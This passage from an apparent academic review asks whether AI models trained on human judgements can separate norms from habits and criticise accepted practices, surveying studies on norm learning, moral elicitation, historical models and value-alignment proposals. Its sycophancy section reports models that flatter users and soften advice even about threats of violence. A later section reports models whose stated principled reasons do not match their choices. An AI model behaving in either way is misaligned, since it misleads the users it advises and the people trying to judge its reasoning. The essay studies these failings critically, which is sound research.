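Wynn and colleagues gave language models this chance. They used 48 arbitrary norms that were unlikely to have appeared in the models' training, such as including a lightning bolt symbol, writing exactly three paragraphs, or using the made-up word "plok" in place of "therefore". In each run, two models that knew the norm discussed difficult exam questions with a newcomer that did not. The two shared their answers and reasoning if the newcomer's message followed the norm, and otherwise replied only "No response." The newcomer, a small model, answered more questions correctly with their help. It mostly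 watched at first and took part more often as the run of 50 questions went on.

When the newcomer had only a memory of its last ten discussions, it largely failed to follow the norms, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 0.3. Using a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet, did not solve the problem. The researchers then added what they call a normative module, a component that uses a second model to rewrite the newcomer's messages to fit the norm. They tried four designs:

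- The first imitated the other members' transcripts directly.
- The second wrote down its best guess at the rule and then applied it.
- The third compared the members' messages with messages from the newcomer that they had refused to answer.
- The fourth also tried to infer what each member believed about the norm.

The modules helped considerably, but how much depended on the model inside them. With the best of three models, messages followed the norm 68.5% of the time on average, compared with about 35% for the other two. Success also depended on irrelevant details, such as which invented word the norm required. One model that imitated transcripts directly began its messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time and "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time when the norm required them.

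The researchers next gave individual members habits that the group didn't enforce. In one run, the norm was to include a lightning bolt. The module identified this norm, but its description also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish", all of which were only habits. The better a model followed the norm, the more it tended to copy the habits.

Psychologists call copying unnecessary actions over-imitation. Children do it too, often because they think the actions are norms, but they copy less when copying has a downside. To test whether the models would also copy less, the researchers limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the other members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Accuracy and norm-following both fell by more than half for the model that had been best at following norms.

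Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models imitate behaviour without working out which parts of it the group enforces. The evidence is stronger for some modules than for others. The researchers instructed the first module to make messages consistent with the patterns in the transcripts, so when it copied habits it was partly doing as they asked. The second module learned only from messages that followed the norm, so it had no failures to compare them with. The third and fourth did have failures to learn from, and they still copied habits, though less.

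Copying everything is also a safe strategy when it carries no penalty, and the group never objected to an unnecessary star. To find out whether the star mattered, the newcomer would have had to leave it out and see whether the others still answered. The results under the word limit are more informative, because the models then had good reason to drop the habits. But the evidence that they kept copying is indirect, since the researchers infer it from the fall in performance. Most of the models were also small. Stronger ones might do better, although in this study the models that followed norms better copied more.

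The experiment uses arbitrary norms, which have no reasons behind them, so it excludes one of the most useful kinds of evidence for telling norms from habits. A newcomer to Oken's hospital could tell the norm of concealing a diagnosis from the senior doctors' taste in ties by asking what good the concealment did. Models may therefore separate norms from habits better when the norms have reasons behind them. A system that mistakes habits for norms will be a poor critic, because it will reproach people who have done nothing wrong.

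### Who supplies the assumptions

Any learner has to favour some hypotheses over others, including someone learning the word "cruel" from examples, so a learner's need for evaluative assumptions is not in itself a defect. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) compares choosing a learning method to betting on what the world is like.

A forecaster who bets on the wrong pattern may learn this from tomorrow's weather, but a system that bets on the wrong standard may never see a prediction fail. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, observes that no data can ever separate two theories that make identical predictions. This is harmless if we only want to predict, but the essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* points out that we may attribute preferences to people in order to satisfy them. Two accounts of the silent physician can predict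 exactly the same conduct and still recommend opposite actions.

Non-reductive accounts lead us to expect that a learner will need evaluative assumptions. If we can identify a practice only in evaluative terms, as Raz holds, then a learner without evaluative assumptions could not identify the practice, let alone people's mistakes in it. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not prove such an account, though, because the theorem would hold even if goodness were identical with some natural property, as long as the learner didn't know which one.

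People often agree about one another's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. Children presumably learn a lot about mistakes from what their parents tell them, but they first have to understand that they are being corrected.

A language model gets many of its assumptions from its training text, in which people constantly explain conduct as kindness, cowardice or habit. It will therefore tend to reject the explanation that a doctor is trying to distress his patients and always failing. It has less evidence for deciding whether a doctor is acting out of kindness or discomfort, because writers disagree about such cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another study in which some people changed their minds about which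 choice was rational after hearing an argument.

Developers add further assumptions when they choose raters, write instructions for them and decide how the raters' choices relate to scores. If developers had trained a system on what physicians in 1961 wrote about their silence and then asked physicians to rate its answers, the writing and the ratings would both have supported the view that the silence was kind, although nobody had checked whether it was.

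## Evidence on whether trained models go beyond their trainers' judgements

If the physicians of 1961 had supplied both the training text and the ratings, the resulting system might still have learned to call their silence a mistake. Trained models can go beyond their trainers' judgements in easier and harder ways. Here are three tests, in rising order of difficulty:

- Outdoing the judges: does a model do better than the individual people it learned from, by their own standard?
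- Anticipating revision: does a model trained only on an earlier record side with the revisions that people made later?
- Convincing participants: does a model offer criticisms of a practice that informed participants accept on reflection?

A medical system of 1961 could have judged more reliably than individual physicians which patients the truth would upset, while still advising silence. To anticipate the later change in practice, it would have had to recommend telling patients the truth. To convince physicians, it would have had to give them reasons for candour that they still accepted after hearing the objections.

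### Chess models that beat the players they learned from

Chess is a good test of whether models can outdo the people they learn from, because players agree on what counts as winning. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small language models with 50 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on records of human games from the website Lichess. The models learned only to predict the next character in a game's record, without being given the rules of chess or the players' ratings. Each model was trained only on games between players below a certain rating, and then played 300 games against a chess program at three levels of strength.

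The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but only at a very low temperature. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its moves. At a temperature of 1, a model makes each move about as often as it predicts the players would. Near 0, it almost always makes the move to which it gives the highest probability.

Zhang and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a model that reproduces its experts' mixture of moves cannot do better than the best of them. A model that always chooses the most likely move can, because this works like a majority vote. Suppose that three players each blunder in a third of all positions, but never in the same ones. Two of the three then make the right move in every position. A model that copies their mixture is right two-thirds of the time, like each player, whereas a model that picks their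 most common move is always right. But if the players all blundered in the same positions, the second model would blunder there too.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. The researchers attribute this to a lack of diversity in its training data, and claim only that a model can remove errors that differ from player to player. Applied to Oken's physicians, the procedure that removes scattered blunders in chess would have removed the views of the tenth of the profession who dissented.

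### Moral verdicts without human labels

Moral questions have no clear test of success like checkmate in chess, so researchers usually compare a model's verdicts with people's. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) asked whether models could match people's verdicts without being given any of them. They used four openly available models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, all pretrained but not post-trained.

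Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, has a model label a collection of claims as true or false. It begins with random labels for a few claims. It then repeatedly proposes a label for another claim, or a new label for an old one, and repairs any contradictions, such as calling A more pleasant than B and B more pleasant than A. It keeps a change that raises the following score, and occasionally keeps one that doesn't, so that the search is less likely to get stuck:

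score = sum of ln P(each label, given its claim and all the other labelled claims) − penalty for contradictions

The first part is high when the model can predict each label from all the others. A set of labels therefore scores well when, according to the model, the labels support one another.

The researchers took 2,024 claims from the collection of everyday judgements used to train Delphi, and 4,096 scenarios from ETHICS, a set of moral questions labelled by paid annotators. On the Delphi collection, all four models agreed with the human labels at least 81% of the time. They did better than the chat versions of the same models, even when the researchers gave the chat versions many labelled examples. On ETHICS, the gains over simply asking the pretrained model depended on the subject:

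| Model | Everyday morality, before and after | Comparing how pleasant two outcomes are, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 65% and 86% | 52% and 60% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 67% and 96% | 49% and 60% |

These results show that pretrained models contain much more information about people's moral verdicts than their first answers suggest. It is less clear whether the models matched the majority verdict more often than individual annotators did. ETHICS kept only scenarios on which annotators largely agreed, for example four out of five. The average annotator matched the majority 80% of the time where four of five agreed, and 100% where all five did. Mistral's 96% could therefore be better or worse than a typical annotator's score. Alizadeh and colleagues compared their method with other ways of using models, not with individual people.

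The researchers also trained models further on the labels that the method produced. On the Delphi collection, three of the four models did slightly better than models trained on human labels, even when scored against human labels. Individual annotators' mistakes may have added noise to the human labels that the coherent labels lacked. But the models trained on human labels started out as chat models, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

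### Why coherence can preserve a prejudice

Alizadeh and colleagues also tested for prejudice, using 8,094 statements, such as "women have the right to equal pay", that pair 213 social groups with 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. On average, the pretrained models answered wrongly 12.0% of the time and the chat models 9.9%. The coherence method reduced the error rate to 4.1%.

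This is a substantial improvement, but the benchmark suits the method unusually well. The correct answer for any given right is the same for every group, and the method favours labels that predict one another. If a model affirms a right for most groups, the method will therefore tend to make it affirm that right for the rest. Some of the original errors may also not have been prejudice. All the models made fewer errors when statements were worded as a group "should have" a right rather than "has" one, and a model that labels as false the statement that women have equal pay rights may be describing the world accurately.

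Suppose a model has learned mainly from the writings of slaveholders and has to label ten claims about rights such as owning property and testifying in court, five about free people and five about enslaved people. If it answers yes for free people and no for enslaved people, every label fits the rule that only free people have these rights. Answering yes to all ten would be just as logically consistent, so the score depends on which pattern the model's training makes more predictable.

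The method may even penalise the beginnings of a reform. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.95 to each label that fits the slaveholders' rule. If one label is changed so that an enslaved man may testify, its probability falls from 0.95 to 0.05. This lowers the score by ln 0.95 − ln 0.05, or about 2.9, and the change probably makes the other nine labels less predictable too. The method would therefore tend to reverse the change, whereas a reformer would treat it as a reason to reconsider the rule.

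Alizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that methods relying on logical consistency alone often fail, because irrelevant features can satisfy the constraints. They regard mutual predictability as the remedy. Mutual predictability helps with features that fit the data only by accident, but a widespread prejudice also makes many verdicts predictable from one another. The method improved results least on religion, sexual orientation and gender identity. We would expect this if people often write about these subjects from a consistent and hostile point of view, though the study did not test that explanation.

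### ProgressGym and the difficulty of removing hindsight

To test whether a model can anticipate a moral revision, researchers need a model that doesn't already know about it. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt in *ProgressGym*, using 38 gigabytes of text from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century. They further trained the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3 separately on each century's text, producing 18 models to stand in for people of those times. They measured each model's values with 5,104 questions grouped into 19 dimensions.

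ProgressGym sets three challenges. One requires a system to keep up with the stand-ins' preferences as they change from century to century, and another requires it to come close to the values of centuries it has not yet reached. The third models how people and systems influence one another. Qiu and colleagues compared systems that only followed each century's preferences with systems that projected the trend forward.

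On the challenge of predicting later values, projecting the trend helped with one training method but not with another. With a reward model, the best system that projected the trend scored 29.5 and the best that only followed it scored 23.3. With training directly on preferences and no reward model, a system that only followed the trend scored 31.7 and the best that projected it scored 31.3. The researchers call these results "merely exploratory and far from conclusive".

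Even much clearer results would not have shown that a model can anticipate moral revisions. Llama 3's original training data included an enormous amount of modern text, so the stand-in for the eighteenth century had probably been trained on accounts of the abolition of slavery. Qiu and colleagues also found that the stand-ins reflected historical trends in values only to a limited extent. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) give a reason to expect this. They found that showing a modern model examples of period prose did not make it write consistently in that style. After further training on period prose, its output passed an automated judge, but human readers could still tell it from genuine period writing. They tentatively conclude that a model may need to be pretrained on period text before it can reliably simulate the views of the past.

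ProgressGym also deliberately makes no assumption about which changes in values were improvements. A system would score as well for correctly predicting a century of growing cruelty as for correctly predicting one of growing kindness. This is sensible for studying the history of opinion, but it means that a high score would show that a system can predict people's values, not that it can identify their mistakes.

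### Models that have read only old text

Several groups have since trained models from scratch on historical text alone. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918. It also describes Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models with cutoff dates between 1913 and 1946. Talkie, one of the largest of these historical models, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on English text published before 1930.

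Keeping later text out of historical training data is difficult. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on books, parliamentary debates, court records and other English text dated between 1700 and 1913. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and notes by later editors from this text.

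Post-training can also bring in modern ideas, because developers commonly use modern language models to write the examples. Luo and colleagues therefore took TypewriterLM's example answers from documents of the period and rejected any answer containing a word that was not in its source, apart from common function words. They still used modern models to write some of the questions and to select examples. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) similarly requires both the pretraining text and the instruction examples to predate the model's cutoff, for models with cutoffs from 1999 onwards.

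Luo and colleagues then asked several historical models about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. The answers from the version of TypewriterLM that leaked most showed some knowledge of 0.6% of the events after 1913. That is low, but its answers showed some knowledge of only 20.3% of the events before 1913, so it might not have retained much of whatever modern text it was trained on. The researchers traced two of its leaks, about the foundation of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to later volumes of journals that had begun before 1913. The library's records dated these volumes by the first year of the series.

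A model that has read about the Civil Rights Act could favour racial equality without anticipating anything, so leaks like the one about the Act could easily spoil a moral test. Luo and colleagues note that leaked modern values are especially hard to detect, because researchers have to draw out particular opinions and judge them. They report that Talkie correctly identified the American president of 1936. They also argue that post-training with feedback from modern models, as is done for other historical models, introduces modern ways of speaking and behaving.

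Researchers have asked at least one of these models moral questions. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 240 people to talk with either Talkie or GPT-5.5, a modern OpenAI model. Participants then predicted whether their model would call certain morally contested situations good, bad or neither, and why. Those who talked with Talkie became less inclined to believe that people used to be more moral than they are now. The experiment measures the effect on modern participants, and Yakura and colleagues warn that it cannot establish what people in 1930 believed.

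Researchers could test whether a model anticipates later changes in moral opinion by comparing its verdicts with those changes. For example, they could ask a model trained only on text up to 1913 whether women in Britain, who did not yet have the vote, should have it. To interpret the answer, they would also need to estimate how opinion was divided in the training text. Support for women's suffrage would be evidence of anticipation if most of that text opposed it and the model could state its reasons. If most of the text supported suffrage, the model might only be repeating the majority.

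Researchers should also test models on reforms that people later rejected. Many educated people before 1914, for instance, favoured eugenics and regarded it as progressive. A model that supported every fashionable reform would be right about suffrage but wrong about eugenics. To judge both correctly, a model would need more than a preference for change, but passing the test would still only show that it agreed with us.

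### Criticism that participants would accept

Readers often think highly of what models write about moral questions. In a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues, cited by Yu and colleagues, people judged models' moral justifications and advice to be comparable to or better than those of professional ethicists. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Garcia and colleagues in which evaluators preferred models' moral judgements but were only modestly better than chance at recognising which ones came from a model. Their preference is therefore unlikely to depend mainly on knowing who wrote the judgement.

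These findings are some evidence that models can write moral advice people respect. But people can like advice that doesn't question their own practices, and they have more reason to resist being told that something they do is wrong. Readers may also prefer an answer because it is fluent, polite or close to what they already think, and they may change their minds after reading an informed reply to it.

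An experiment could separate persuasiveness from correctness by having the same model argue both sides. Suppose researchers showed some physicians a model's criticism of concealing diagnoses, and showed others its criticism of disclosing them. If 60% of each group accepted the criticism they read, that would reflect the model's writing skill more than the merits of either practice. The researchers could also insert a false claim into some of the arguments to see whether readers noticed. They could then give the physicians the best available reply to the criticism and ask again a month later whether they accepted it.

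Experienced physicians could check a criticism's facts, hear the other side, and still accept a mistaken criticism or reject a correct one. But the test is worth running, because it is much more demanding than relying on a reader's first impression.

| Test | System | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoing the judges, in chess | Models with 50 million parameters | Passed by two of the three models, where players' errors differed |
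| Outdoing the judges, on moral questions | Four pretrained models, 7 to 70 billion parameters, with the coherence method | Close agreement with collective labels, but no comparison with individual annotators |
| Anticipating revision | ProgressGym's models, 8 and 70 billion parameters | Inconclusive, because the models had already read modern text |
| Anticipating revision | Talkie, 13 billion parameters | Not tested, though it gave moral verdicts in another experiment |
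| Convincing participants | Models in the studies of moral advice | Readers often preferred the models' answers, but the test requires acceptance on reflection |

### Agreeing with the user and softening the advice

Sycophancy makes it harder to tell whether a model can criticise a practice. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) cites Cheng and colleagues (2025), who found that models tend to protect users' self-image and to affirm both sides of moral conflicts. A sycophantic model repeats the user's verdicts, which may differ from those of the wider practice. It might defend concealment when talking to a physician who practised it, but attack it when talking to a patient who resented it. Researchers testing whether a model can criticise a practice should therefore hide the participant's opinion from the model.

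Van Nuenen's own study gave four models 11,565 posts from a Reddit forum about relationships and compared their advice with the highest-voted suitable comments. He chose inexpensive, widely used models rather than the strongest available, and one had 8 billion parameters. In one post, a man resented that he would have to pay most of the cost of a house because his girlfriend earned less. The top comment called him selfish and told him to break up with her because she deserved better. A model thanked him for sharing his feelings and suggested that he reflect on his priorities.

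Van Nuenen counted words and phrases associated with different kinds of advice. In human comments, language urging action was about five times as common as language that only validated feelings. In the models' advice, validating language was about four times as common as language urging action. The models mentioned "gaslighting" and "red flags" about as often as people did, so they seemed to detect many of the same problems.

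Van Nuenen tested whether models are cautious only when a situation is unclear, using 153 posts on which at least 70% of the suitable comments favoured leaving. On those involving abuse or threats to safety, the models recommended leaving about half as often as people did. When he raised the required level of agreement from 50% to 80%, the gap between people and models doubled.

The models did not repeat this community's verdicts, but they did not criticise them either, since a critic would have explained why someone should stay. Van Nuenen does not treat the forum as correct, and voters who have heard one side of a quarrel may be too quick to recommend leaving, so some restraint may be wise. But a model that is equally restrained about a threat of violence has probably learned a general way of giving advice and is not judging the case.

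### What training can take away

A critic sometimes has to argue from a point of view that most people around her don't share. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, show how a model can lose this ability. They trained versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism, in multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. Each model had 12 training runs, one for each side of six disagreements.

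The models soon chose the favoured side on nearly all the test questions, including questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of training. This was partly the intended effect. But as training continued, the models also became worse at answering from the other side when told to. This was mostly because they could no longer identify which answer belonged to which point of view, not because they identified the right answer and refused to give it.

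Further training on matching answers to points of view restored much of the lost ability while largely preserving the models' usual preference. Developers can therefore give a model a default opinion without making it unable to represent the opposing one. The earlier training was deliberately one-sided, and Dierking and colleagues do not claim that it represents the post-training of models that companies release, which usually combines many aims. It is closer to the case of Oken's physicians, because a system that only they had rated might have lost the ability to represent Hooker's objection as well as the tendency to make it.

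Training can also weaken a concern that people seldom ask a model to express. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that had received extra training on 3,000 artificial texts expressing compassion for animals. They then trained one copy on 5,000 ordinary helpful answers and another on 5,000 programming examples. Another language model graded the models' answers to 30 English questions about the treatment of animals.

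The original model scored 60.2%. Training on helpful answers lowered the score to 35.7%, while training on programming raised it to 65.2%, a change that was not statistically significant. The researchers also trained copies using reinforcement learning with a reward model, and tested them on 114 questions in several languages. The copy trained for helpfulness scored 15.4% and the one trained on programming scored 30.3%. The original model would have scored about 44% on this larger set, judging by its results in English and in other languages, so training on programming did not preserve its concern for animals in this case.

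Animal welfare is relevant here because many critics think accepted ways of treating animals are badly wrong. If ordinary training for helpfulness weakens a model's concern for animals, it may make the model less likely to raise such criticisms, even if nobody intended this. But the evidence comes from one small model, a short test and a single judge. The researchers had also added the concern by special training, so it may have been more fragile than concerns the model learned from ordinary writing. The helpful examples might also have taught the model to give shorter answers, which would mention fewer considerations of any kind. Asking both copies of the model for detailed answers would help show whether the concern had gone or the model had only stopped raising it unprompted.

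### Moral language and moral reasons

A model can use the language of criticism without being guided by the reasons it gives. Kasat and colleagues gave six moral dilemmas, including one about whether a doctor should tell the truth, to 13 models with between 8 and 671 billion parameters, and collected more than 600 responses. Another language model assigned each response to one of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment, through keeping to society's rules, to following universal principles.

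The two highest stages accounted for 86% of the models' responses, compared with about 20% in Kasat and colleagues' figures for people. Each model's stage hardly varied between dilemmas. In most models, the reasons and choices broadly agreed, but a few gave higher-stage reasons alongside choices that the researchers associated with lower stages. The mismatch was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B. Kasat and colleagues suggest that post-training teaches models to sound like mature moral reasoners without reasoning like them.

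The proportion of high-stage answers is weak evidence for this. Models learn from books and articles, whose writers state principles more carefully than most people do in an interview, so we would expect models to use principled language whether or not the principles guide their answers. The mismatch between reasons and choices is more troubling, but Kohlberg classified people by their reasons, not their choices, and someone could defend either option at almost any stage. So it is hard to say that a choice belongs to a lower stage than the reasons given for it.

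Researchers could change a relevant fact to test more directly whether a model's stated reason guides its advice. Suppose the model's advice is that a doctor should disclose a diagnosis because the patient has a right to decide what he knows. That advice should change if the patient asks not to be told. If the model gives the same advice and the same reason, the reason was probably not guiding the advice.

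## Training on revisable standards, and the effect on the practice

Raters' choices don't include the reasons behind them, so several researchers propose training models on something closer to those reasons, such as the norms of a role, what people pay attention to when they choose, the rulings of institutions, or written principles. An objection to all these proposals is that someone has to say what the norms or principles are, and developers who settle this by asking people and counting their answers are still relying on a headcount, only at an earlier stage.

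### Standards for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers misread the comparisons they collect from raters. A rater who says how well an answer follows its instructions is judging it as an answer of a certain kind, much as Raz says we judge a lecture as a lecture, not saying that it is good for the user all things considered. A score built from such judgements can guide a system that does one narrow job, such as planning a trip, where people usually know how to trade time against comfort. It is a poor guide for an assistant that helps someone for years, because that person's preferences will change.

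An assistant aligned with a person's preferences could aim at what she would prefer if she knew more or had thought longer. But some changes of preference aren't corrections of earlier mistakes. Someone may take up an art to learn to appreciate it, or may come to want little because her surroundings offer little. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that developers align an assistant with the ideal of a good assistant, and other systems with the standards of their own roles. Everyone with a stake in a role would negotiate its standards.

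A system trained in this way needn't repeat participants' verdicts, since what most medical advisers do may violate the standards of a good one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer the complaint about headcounts by saying that negotiation is different from adding up preferences. They favour contractualist methods for finding principles that people with different interests could all accept. A rule that nine doctors like and one patient has good reason to reject would win a vote but fail this test. This is a good reply, but its success depends on who negotiates. If Oken's physicians had negotiated the role of a medical adviser by themselves, they would probably have made discretion about bad news one of its duties.

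The same paper suggests that formal theories of argument could help models to reason about norms. In one such theory, people list arguments and say which ones attack which, and a procedure works out which arguments survive. Suppose there are four:

- A: Doctors should conceal the diagnosis, because the truth harms patients.
- B: The truth seldom harms patients. (This attacks A.)
- C: The studies behind B covered only patients awaiting operations. (This attacks B.)
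- D: Later studies of cancer patients had the same result. (This attacks C.)

Nothing attacks D, so it defeats C. B then has no undefeated attacker, so it defeats A. This result doesn't depend on how many physicians believe A. Developers could generate consistent sets of arguments like this from people's initial judgements and train a model on them. People would still decide which arguments to include and which attacks succeed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that we can only check a theory of reasoning against our own judgements. They think such a theory is still worth having because it makes precise what we would be accepting.

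### Thick models of value and the moral graph

Preference data would record the abolition of slavery as a change of taste, with no sign that it was an improvement. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, make this complaint and a similar one about principles written as plain text. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, the instruction to be helpful could justify giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas behind them. Neither preferences nor plain text contains any account of what a value is. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", named partly after thick concepts, which restrict what can count as a value or a norm. They describe four kinds of restriction:

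- Form or subject. A value must be part of living well and not just a means to something else, which excludes acquiring wealth.
- Connection to a practice. A community must actually accept a norm, so a mere trend doesn't qualify.
- Function. A value should prove useful from many points of view, as honesty tends to, and people should be able to justify a norm to one another.
- Improvement. A new value should correct an error or omission in an older one, or reconcile two that conflict.

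Edelman and colleagues compare these restrictions to a grammar, which determines how people can form sentences but not what they say. The comparison makes the restrictions sound slightly more neutral than they are, because deciding that wealth is only a means, or that one value corrects another, is already an evaluation, as non-reductive accounts would lead us to expect. Edelman and colleagues accept that they are taking a stance on what values are, but deny that it commits them to any one moral theory. They also describe the approach as still mostly theoretical.

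Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried out one such model on 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant considered how a chatbot should answer one of three people: a Christian girl thinking about an abortion, a parent whose son won't do his homework, or someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January carried. GPT-4 then asked participants what they would pay attention to in such a choice, and whether it mattered to them in itself. It summarised the result on a "values card", and 97% of participants arrived at one. According to the paper, people who began by wanting to tell the girl what the Bible says came to focus on such things as whether she could consult mentors with more experience of life.

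GPT-4 then wrote stories about people who moved from one of these values to another. Participants said whether the person in the story had become wiser, meaning that the new value clarified what had mattered in the old one or balanced it against something else. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows.

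Klingefjord and colleagues ranked the values with PageRank, a method devised for ranking web pages, which gives an arrow more weight if the value it comes from ranks highly. Suppose one arrow runs from "spare the patient distress" to "tell him if he asks", and another runs from that second value to "help him say how much he wants to know". The last two values have each won one comparison, so they would tie on a count of wins. With its usual settings, PageRank gives the three values about 18%, 34% and 47% of the total weight. In the abortion case, a value called "Informed Autonomy", from a participant with relevant experience, rose to the top under PageRank as more people took part, but slipped slightly when the researchers counted direct votes.

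Of the participants surveyed, 89.1% felt well represented, 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value had not come out as the wisest, and 75.2% said they had gained respect for the other participants. These figures are striking for a study that included abortion as a topic, but they measure satisfaction and do not show that the winning values were wise.

Each arrow still depends on a majority. Klingefjord and colleagues reply that averaging people's values would select the middle of opinion and lose what people learn as their values change. Their participants could recognise a gain in wisdom that they had not made themselves, so a value that few people held could still win. This answers part of the objection, because the majority is judging a reasoned change. However, GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain, so participants may have been approving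 of the storytelling. The researchers acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the result. They could test for the effect of the storytelling by showing a second group stories in which each change runs the other way.

A moral graph can revise the participants' standards as well as their verdicts, but only through steps that most of them recognise as improvements. The graph might have helped Oken's physicians see that asking a patient what he wants to know is a better way of caring for him. It would do little in a society whose members all despised the people they harmed.

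### Institutions and conventions

Communities also revise their norms through courts, councils and professional boards. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, argues that AI systems should be able to find such institutions and follow their rulings as they change, instead of learning a fixed set of values. In 2018 she and the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell compared a reward function to a contract. No contract covers every situation, so courts and customs fill the gaps. An AI system needs something similar when its reward function gives no guidance.

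On this proposal, the system gets its evaluative judgement from the institution's rulings. A system that followed them would stop repeating a verdict once the institution had overturned it. Learning to tell a group's norms from its habits is hard, as the models that copied both showed. Edelman and colleagues mention one method, which is to look for collective behaviour that individuals' own desires don't explain. This should pick out queueing, since people don't usually enjoy waiting. It could miss the norm of concealing a cancer diagnosis from the patient, because many doctors presumably also wanted to avoid the conversation.

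A court can rule against the majority if it finds the majority's reasons bad, so a system that follows institutions does not have to follow majority opinion. But it will apply an institution's standards until the institution revises them. A system that followed the American Medical Association's code before 1980, when the code first mentioned honesty, would have found no fault with doctors who withheld a diagnosis. A defender of Hadfield's approach could say that institutions at least give people a way to complain, but patients who never learned their diagnosis could not have used it.

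Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) credit Hadfield with a critical role in most of the ideas in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They extend the approach from formal institutions to everyday conventions. On their theory, conduct is appropriate if it fits the conventions of its setting, including conventions about what people reward and punish. For example, a joke that is appropriate from a comedy-writing assistant may be inappropriate from one that handles customers' complaints.

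Of these proposals, this one comes closest to saying that participants' approval settles what is right, because it uses only the evaluative judgements participants already make. One answer is that there are many communities and their conventions change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites later work in which Leibo and colleagues argue that AI systems should accommodate locally coherent communities rather than converge on one standard. Approval would then be counted within each community instead of globally, which protects minorities from majorities elsewhere but doesn't protect dissenters from their own neighbours. A system can use a theory of appropriateness to judge when criticism would be out of place, but that criticism may still be correct.

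### Values as inputs and written principles

Klingefjord and colleagues drew on the philosopher Ruth Chang's account of how values fit together. Chang thinks that developers go wrong when they use something non-evaluative, such as people's clicks or choices, as a proxy for a value, and that they should build values into a system as inputs from the start. She also holds that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. A person can then settle the matter only by committing to one of them, so Chang thinks a system should recognise such cases and hand the choice back to the person.

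Using kindness as an input would avoid the single scale of preference scores, but it might not avoid the headcount, because developers would need examples of kindness and somebody would have to label them. Chang could reply that people who disagree about the labels are at least disagreeing about kindness, whereas we learn nothing about kindness from a click until someone interprets it.

Developers who write a constitution also begin with values. In Anthropic's original method, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of principles. For a later version, members of the public proposed principles online and voted on them, and researchers kept those with the broadest support. Tomašev and colleagues report that the resulting model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on standard tests. But principles with broad support are often vague. One such principle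 was "The AI should be fun". Klingefjord and colleagues doubt that agreement on such statements is agreement about values at all.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement. Tomašev and colleagues quote its claim that judgement "can adapt to novel situations", while rigid rules can lead to poor outcomes. Anthropic writes that it does not want its own mistakes, or those of the present time and place, to limit Claude's ethics. If Claude comes to see further than people do, Anthropic hopes it will help them see further too, through legitimate dialogue and argument. But Anthropic also wants Claude to keep a strong default towards conventional behaviour, and to treat serious conflict with widely shared values as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong.

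The constitution thus permits a good deal of criticism in words but much less independent action. A medical system that followed such a text in 1961 could have urged doctors to be candid, but presumably would not have secretly told patients what their doctors withheld. However, a company's hopes for its models are not evidence of how they behave. People's existing views also now enter through the few people who draft the text and through the training data from which the model learned what words like "good" and "wise" mean. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that a model could work well from such words, but worry that nobody could then inspect its values or tell whether they were the best available or only the average.

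| Proposal | Where evaluative judgement enters | Ratifying it can avoid | Ratifying it may keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms of a role | When people negotiate the standards, and when the system applies them | Repeating verdicts | Unrevised standards, if some of those affected have no say |
| Moral graph | When people judge whether a change of value is a gain in wisdom | Repeating verdicts and, in part, never revising standards | Unrevised standards where most people see nothing to improve |
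| Changing institutions | In the institution's rulings | Repeating verdicts that it has overturned | Its standards, until it changes them |
| Appropriateness | In conventional approval and disapproval | Repeating one community's verdicts everywhere | Each community's own verdicts and standards |
| Values as inputs | When designers choose and label values, and when a user commits herself | Repeating a majority's verdict where options are on a par | Unrevised standards, if designers fix the list |
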